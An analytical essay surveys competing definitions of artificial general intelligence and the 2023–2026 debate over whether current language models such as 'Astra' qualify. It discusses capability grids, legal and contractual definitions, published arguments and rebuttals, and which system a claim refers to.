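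Some of that gap comes from how the comparison was made. Naam used estimates based on an index of other test scores instead of METR's direct measurements, and some of the tasks that employees tried may have been impossible. The people METR hires also start without knowing the project, so they take longer than an employee would, and the same work counts as a longer task. These differences could account for much of the 33-fold gap, but OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

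Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six of the newest models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One of the six, GPT-6.2 Astra, had just scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

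## Definitions and published arguments that AGI has or has not arrived

A system that wins every ARC-AGI-3 game but falls short of Epoch's standard for an employee may be AGI under one definition but not another. Some people who argue about AGI disagree about what current systems can do. Others agree about that but disagree about how much ability AGI requires or which system they are judging.

### From two columns to five grades

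Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier accounts of AGI before designing the DeepMind grid, which sorts systems by breadth and level of performance. From the "Competent" row upwards, they compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a Finnish translation program is not compared with people who can't read Finnish. "Competent" begins at the median of that group, "Expert" at the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

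Simple rule-based programs are in the narrow column of the "Emerging" row, one row below Siri and Alexa. The example is SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that took typed commands about a simulated world of toy blocks. ELIZA isn't in the grid, but it would fit in the same cell. ChatGPT is on the same row in the general column, so by level alone, it ranks with SHRDLU and below Siri.

A system in the general column must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and its row depends on the level it reaches on most of them. Morris and colleagues don't specify the exact share of tasks it must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people don't do everything well either.

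They also matched other people's definitions of AGI to rows of the general column. The table includes definitions by Shane Legg, who suggested the term to Goertzel; Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London; and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg.

| Source of the definition | What it requires | Matching row |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Enough breadth, even with many errors | Emerging |
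| Legg | Doing the cognitive tasks that people typically can | Competent |
| Shanahan | Being able to learn as wide a range of tasks as a person | Competent |
| Suleyman | Completing complex tasks with many steps in the real world | Competent |
| OpenAI's charter | Outdoing people at most economically valuable work | Virtuoso |

In 2023, one person could therefore call ChatGPT an AGI and another could deny it without disagreeing about a single thing it could do.

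In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grid a valuable starting point, but argue that breadth comes in degrees and a choice between narrow and general is too crude. They propose five grades of breadth, plus a zero for anything that can't do a task in any field.

| Grade | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, such as a single game, without being able to apply the skill to similar ones |
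| G.2 | Master a family of similar tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Succeed in several fields that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work |
| G.4 | Succeed in most fields of human thought |
| G.5 | Do every cognitive task that people can |

On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of generality, AlphaGo gets G.1 and ChatGPT-3.5 gets G.3. They are right that breadth has degrees, and their scale separates a Go program from one that plays many board games, whereas the grid puts both in its narrow column. The scale is less helpful for language models because G.3 covers everything from a handful of fields to just under half of them, so a much broader successor to ChatGPT-3.5 could get the same grade. It also doesn't define "succeed", so a tester has to decide how good an attempt must be.

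Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy separately from generality, and they rate AlphaGo as more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5. AlphaGo chooses its own moves throughout a game, while ChatGPT-3.5 needs a person to start each task and check the result. A system can therefore become more general without becoming more autonomous, but some critics of the claim that AGI has arrived treat autonomy as part of general intelligence.

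In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, moved further from a single label by proposing a list of cognitive abilities on which to compare AI systems with people. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, lists ten, from perception and attention to social cognition. It reports that current models beat most people at mathematics and factual recall but lag behind them at learning from new experience and reading social situations. DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities that it thought most lacked them. Without such tests, nobody could yet reliably compare systems with people on all ten.

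### Definitions with legal or financial consequences

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the makers of "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition sets no minimum number of tasks. According to one of the act's recitals, the explanatory notes before the legal text, models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on a large amount of data should count as displaying significant generality.

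In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission used training computation instead of parameter count. As a rough guide, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, would count as general-purpose under the recital but falls far short of the Commission's threshold. GPT-3, whose training took about three times the threshold, would count under both.

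The two numbers are useful because a company knows them before it runs any tests and bigger models have generally been broader, but they don't measure what a model can do. The Commission recognises exceptions, such as a large model that only transcribes speech, so in doubtful cases someone still has to look at what tasks the model can do. The act doesn't require human-level ability, so a "general-purpose" model in European law can be very far from AGI.

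OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a much higher standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that this definition focuses on results and could be measured, but they point out that some kinds of intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. A system might also be able to do valuable work that laws or customs prevent it from doing. It isn't clear whether the charter includes physical work. Morris and colleagues suspect that it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021.

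Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Under the charter's definition, a system could therefore become AGI, or stop being AGI, because wages had changed. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans OpenAI meant and what the AI would be smarter at.

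The vagueness of "AGI" mattered commercially because of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which began investing in the company in 2019. According to Huxiu, Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The clause was meant to prevent one company from owning something so important, but the contract didn't define AGI. In 2023 the companies added a second trigger, a profit of around $100 billion. Profit can be measured, but it doesn't require a general system, since a narrow program that was very good at trading shares could have earned that much.

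OpenAI and Microsoft revised the agreement again on 28 October 2025. Scientific American reported that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to post-AGI models until 2032. The magazine asked how the panel would decide. According to Huxiu, the companies replaced the terms that depended on AGI with fixed dates in April 2026, so the panel may never have to decide. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and the revenue sharing until 2030, regardless of what OpenAI declares.

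Fixed dates solved the commercial problem without anyone defining AGI. They also reduced the commercial consequences of OpenAI saying that AGI had arrived. When a reporter asked Greg Brockman in September 2026 whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer connected to the Microsoft agreement and was now more about the company's mission. A year earlier, a formal declaration could have changed Microsoft's rights. Huxiu declines to infer a motive from this sequence, and there may have been many business reasons for the change.

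### The 2023 case for breadth

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig base their argument on five kinds of breadth. Language models could discuss almost any topic that people had written about online, do many kinds of task and converse in dozens of languages. Some could also work with images, sound or robots. A model could also take on a new task from a description or a few examples in its prompt.

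The last of these matters most to their argument because it extends a model's range beyond the tasks in its training to anything a person can describe. Earlier programs lacked it. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, dealt only with bacterial infections, and SYSTRAN only translated. In their view, even a program trained on several tasks was narrow if engineers had chosen all the tasks in advance.

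"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" compares language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable and had very little memory, but engineers could program it for many kinds of calculation, and later machines improved on it without changing that basic property. The comparison shows that a system can be general before it performs well. But when ENIAC was working properly, a correct program gave a correct answer. A language model that is working properly can still invent court cases when clearly asked for a list of real ones, so its ability to accept a request is much weaker evidence that it can do the task.

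Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give four reasons why most commentators disagreed with them: doubts about the tests, commitment to other theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences. Only the first is directly about the evidence. Some critics insist that an AGI must be built in a certain way, for example with explicit symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that passing a good test should be enough, and that if it isn't, people should improve the test. This is a sensible rule for judging breadth, because breadth concerns what a system can do.

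They concede, however, that existing tests were not good enough. When a person passes a law exam, we can assume they are competent at a range of related tasks. That assumption isn't safe for a model, because its developers may have tuned it to the exact kinds of question in the exam.

Three years later Agüera y Arcas had not changed his mind. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. Musser notes that language and reasoning are separate in people. Some people with brain damage can't understand or speak words but can still play chess and do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't have this separation, and that they can now use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

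Two pioneers of AGI research told Musser that today's systems still fall short, for different reasons. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do. This is Chollet's efficiency criterion, which doesn't measure how many tasks a finished system can do. Goertzel had been using OpenAI's Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. This objection concerns its level of performance more than its breadth. Goertzel is an accomplished researcher, and a machine that matched him across most cognitive tasks would be well above the "Competent" row.

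### An argument from equal treatment

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, made a more systematic case in the journal Nature in February. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. The boundary is vague, but there are clear cases on each side, such as people and pocket calculators.
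2. People have general intelligence although nobody is perfect or good at everything. A machine therefore doesn't have to be either, and it doesn't have to think like a person or surpass people.
3. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They should judge machines in the same way.
4. Language models converse well, win gold medals in olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields.
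5. No single result is decisive, but general intelligence is the best explanation of all of them together.

Erika Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance in several fields and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues argue that models had reached the first two tiers, which is more than anyone requires of a stranger before crediting them with general intelligence.

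They also answer a series of objections, several of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and its readers quote.

| Objection | Answer by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Models make things up | People also have false memories and biases, and often state them confidently |
| Models have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi spoke only when asked, and accurate answers would still have been intelligent |
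| Models have no body | People would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio |
| Models need far more data than children do | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as an equal who took one |
| Models have no picture of the physical world | They need only be able to predict what would happen if things were different |

The answer about the chess master is right if the question is how well someone plays now, but slow learning becomes a limit when a job involves tasks that nobody prepared the system for. The answer about false memories is also incomplete. Elisa Freschi, one of the readers, replied that models make different kinds of mistakes from people. In experiments by Vafa and colleagues, people were poor at predicting where a model would fail, so a model that made no more mistakes than a person could still be harder to rely on.

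The third step is the argument's weakest. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already conceded, in their remarks about exams, that a few good answers reveal less about a model than about a person. A fair judge would apply the same standard to people and machines, but might well need more evidence to conclude that a machine had met it.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin notes in the Daily Nous discussion that a shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple is real. If many people had spent years making convincing fakes, a glance would no longer be enough, and asking for more evidence would not be prejudice against fake fruit. Maudlin also imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed message. He argues that this table would pass any typed test without being at all intelligent. The table is a good objection to inferring intelligence from behaviour, but it would be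 extremely general by Morris and colleagues' criterion, because it could do nearly any text-only task.

Other readers noticed that Chen and colleagues change the meaning of "general intelligence" during their argument. Daniel Story pointed out that they first define it by what humans can do, then call it biased to require physical tasks that humans can do. They could avoid this by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks from the start, as Morris and colleagues do.

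Will Conner objected that an alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent, and that general intelligence may require forming new goals and pursuing them in unfamiliar situations. Whether it does depends partly on how general intelligence is defined. Initiative matters to an employer who wants a system to spot problems nobody has mentioned, but not to someone who wants a list of questions answered.

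*Turing cycles* (2026) observes that Chen and colleagues also slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Companies and investors have attached much larger expectations to the second phrase, though it adds only one word. A reader could accept that language models have general intelligence and still be misled by a headline that AGI is here.

### Two replies

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on their short reply in *Nature*. They argue that good benchmark results don't establish general intelligence, because developers can train models to do well on tests and because tests leave out the uncertainty and changing goals of real situations. They also accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI, which originally required flexible, reliable ability in new situations.

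The criticism of benchmarks is fair, since the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 but fell short in Epoch's trials of real work. AGI never had one original definition, though Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat definitions based on useful work as a later departure. Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that could replace people in industrial and military operations. The emphasis on learning and unfamiliar problems came from Goertzel and his circle a few years later.

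They also argue that similar answers can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people. The pigeons could do it with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they reasoned as humans do. In a more recent experiment, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models tended to give a confident verdict.

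This result matters even to someone who cares only about what a system can do. Judging a source includes recognising when there isn't enough evidence, so a model that can't do that is worse at the task, however often its verdicts match people's. The pigeon example is less of a problem for Chen and colleagues' argument, because they relied on results in many fields, whereas the pigeons had learned to sort photographs.

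Quattrociocchi and colleagues' economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that few firms have earned much from it. Such figures depend on costs, regulation and how quickly firms reorganise, as well as on what AI can do. Some of their other evidence is out of date. They say models struggle with long tasks, but by November 2026 METR was reporting success on software tasks that take a person about a week.

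Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects to using behaviour as evidence at all. He argues that engineers build language models to produce text that looks thoughtful, so treating that text as proof of thought is circular. He would say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves "as if" it knows the law.

The circularity charge is strong against the Turing test, since a persona prompt can tell a model exactly how to seem human. The charge is much weaker when someone can check the result of a task. Salvaggio accepts this for programming, where code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He contrasts programming with consoling a lonely person, who may feel better after talking to a chatbot while becoming more isolated. He advises describing what a system does in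 each case instead of assuming a "general" aptitude. People can follow this advice without accepting his view that models don't think, and enough such descriptions would show how broad a system is.

### September 2026

In an interview reported by the AGI Society, Brockman was more definite than he had been at the press briefing on Astra, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." At the briefing he had stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer, such as filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than a person. Computer use is better evidence of breadth than a game score because so much office work is done on a computer, but Astra still scored well below the maximum on OSWorld 2.0, which tests that ability.

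Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived but did not define it, and the AGI Society found that neither he nor Brockman had named a test or a threshold. OpenAI's leaders disagreed among themselves. Sam Altman, who had dismissed AGI as a marketing term and "very poorly defined", told TIME about a week before the launch that OpenAI had not quite reached it, according to Huxiu. He expected the company to have an internal system by the end of 2026 that he would call AGI. At around the same time, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there.

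Huxiu describes better evidence from people who used Astra. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School had it build a website where visitors can walk through the ancient Library of Alexandria, read scrolls and compare historians' theories of its destruction. The project combined programming, historical research, design and storytelling. In a demonstration by OpenAI, Astra was asked to make a job-search site for someone changing careers. Its predecessor worked for more than 13 minutes without asking anything, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. Morris and colleagues regard knowing when to ask for help as a requirement for generality. But Mollick had early access and OpenAI chose its own demonstration, so neither example shows how often Astra fails.

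Some evidence also suggested that AI was weak at open-ended work. Suleyman had proposed testing whether an AI could make $1 million within months, starting with $100,000. Huxiu reports that an AI running a shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months, after falling behind on the rent and approving staff leave indiscriminately. New shops can also fail under human managers, though usually for other reasons.

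Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted that Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence. He expected people to find things that a child can do and Astra can't. Such failures would refute a claim that Astra can do everything people can, but they would not show that it was narrow, because a system can be broad and still have gaps, as people do. How much they counted against its generality would depend on how many there were and how much else relied on the missing abilities.

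Rebecca Johnson went further, objecting that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem" because no definition is stable enough to test a system against. She concluded that the public evidence doesn't establish that Astra is AGI, though her reasoning also implies that it can't establish the opposite.

Because there is no agreed definition of AGI, the AGI Society compared Astra with many proposed tests. These include the Turing test, the Coffee Test (a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen) and the Employment Test (a machine must do jobs that people are paid for). They also include ten tasks proposed by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The society reports that Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. For the Turing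 test, it had to use results from earlier GPT models.

This approach is more informative than Huang's, although a long list of tests doesn't settle how many a system has to pass. The table sorts some of the main disagreements by topic.

| Disagreement | What it is about | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a model general if it attempts many tasks but often gets them wrong? | Definition | An agreed standard for each task |
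| Does general intelligence require goals of one's own, or a body? | Definition | Stating which tasks count |
| Do high test scores carry over to unfamiliar work? | Evidence | Trials on new tasks, with failures counted |
| Does Astra fail at things that children can do? | Evidence | Attempts by many people to find such failures |
| Does a result from another OpenAI system count for Astra? | Unit of judgment | Naming the system that did the work |

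### One model, its tools or a whole laboratory

People often say that "AI" can do something without specifying which system did it. The narrowest system they could mean is a single model, but a model alone only produces text or other output, and what it can accomplish depends on the software around it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can have a very different profile with different tools and surroundings. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that people use the word "agent" for a system that merely calls tools, one that pursues a goal over many steps and one that adapts over time, so a claim that "agents" are general could refer to any of these.

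It usually makes sense to count tools that the system chooses and operates itself. If a model recognises when it needs a calculator and uses it correctly, it can do arithmetic for the purposes of the person who asked. People also rely on tools, as accountants do on spreadsheets, and Morris and colleagues suggest that tests may sometimes need to let people use their usual tools as well. But the tester has to say which tools were included, as ARC Prize did when it published Astra's scores with two harnesses.

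Help from people, by contrast, can make an AI system seem more general than it is. Morris and colleagues' grid includes a category for systems that are general but not AI. Their example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that can handle a huge range of tasks because it passes small jobs to human workers. Likewise, if an engineer has to break a project into steps for a model and correct each one, some of the model's apparent breadth comes from the engineer.

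The broadest definition of a system counts everything a laboratory has built. By that standard, DeepMind would have had a fairly general system years ago, because it had one program for Go and another for predicting protein shapes. The grid lists both programs as narrow because neither could do the other's job, and a person had to know which one to use.

A few days after Brockman and Huang spoke, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that a smooth outside force can make them "blow up", producing infinite speeds. According to the AGI Society, an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra helped put it into a form that a computer could check. This distinction matters because the proof's timing made it easy to treat as support for the claims about Astra.

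Astra did that work, which is difficult in itself, but it did not make the discovery. Customers who paid for Astra in September did not have access to the internal model's abilities. The proof is relevant to the separate claim that OpenAI as a company was close to AGI, but only if the internal model was also good at other kinds of work.

The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't establish that OpenAI's internal model was AGI. Solving a problem that mathematicians had worked on for generations without success shows extraordinary ability in one field, as Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov did in chess. It also answers Salvaggio's charge of circularity for this task, because the developers had no existing solution to train the model on. But a system built only to search for proofs might have found the proof too. A person who could solve the problem could almost certainly also plan a train journey or notice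 that a friend was upset, but researchers would have to test the model to find out whether it can.
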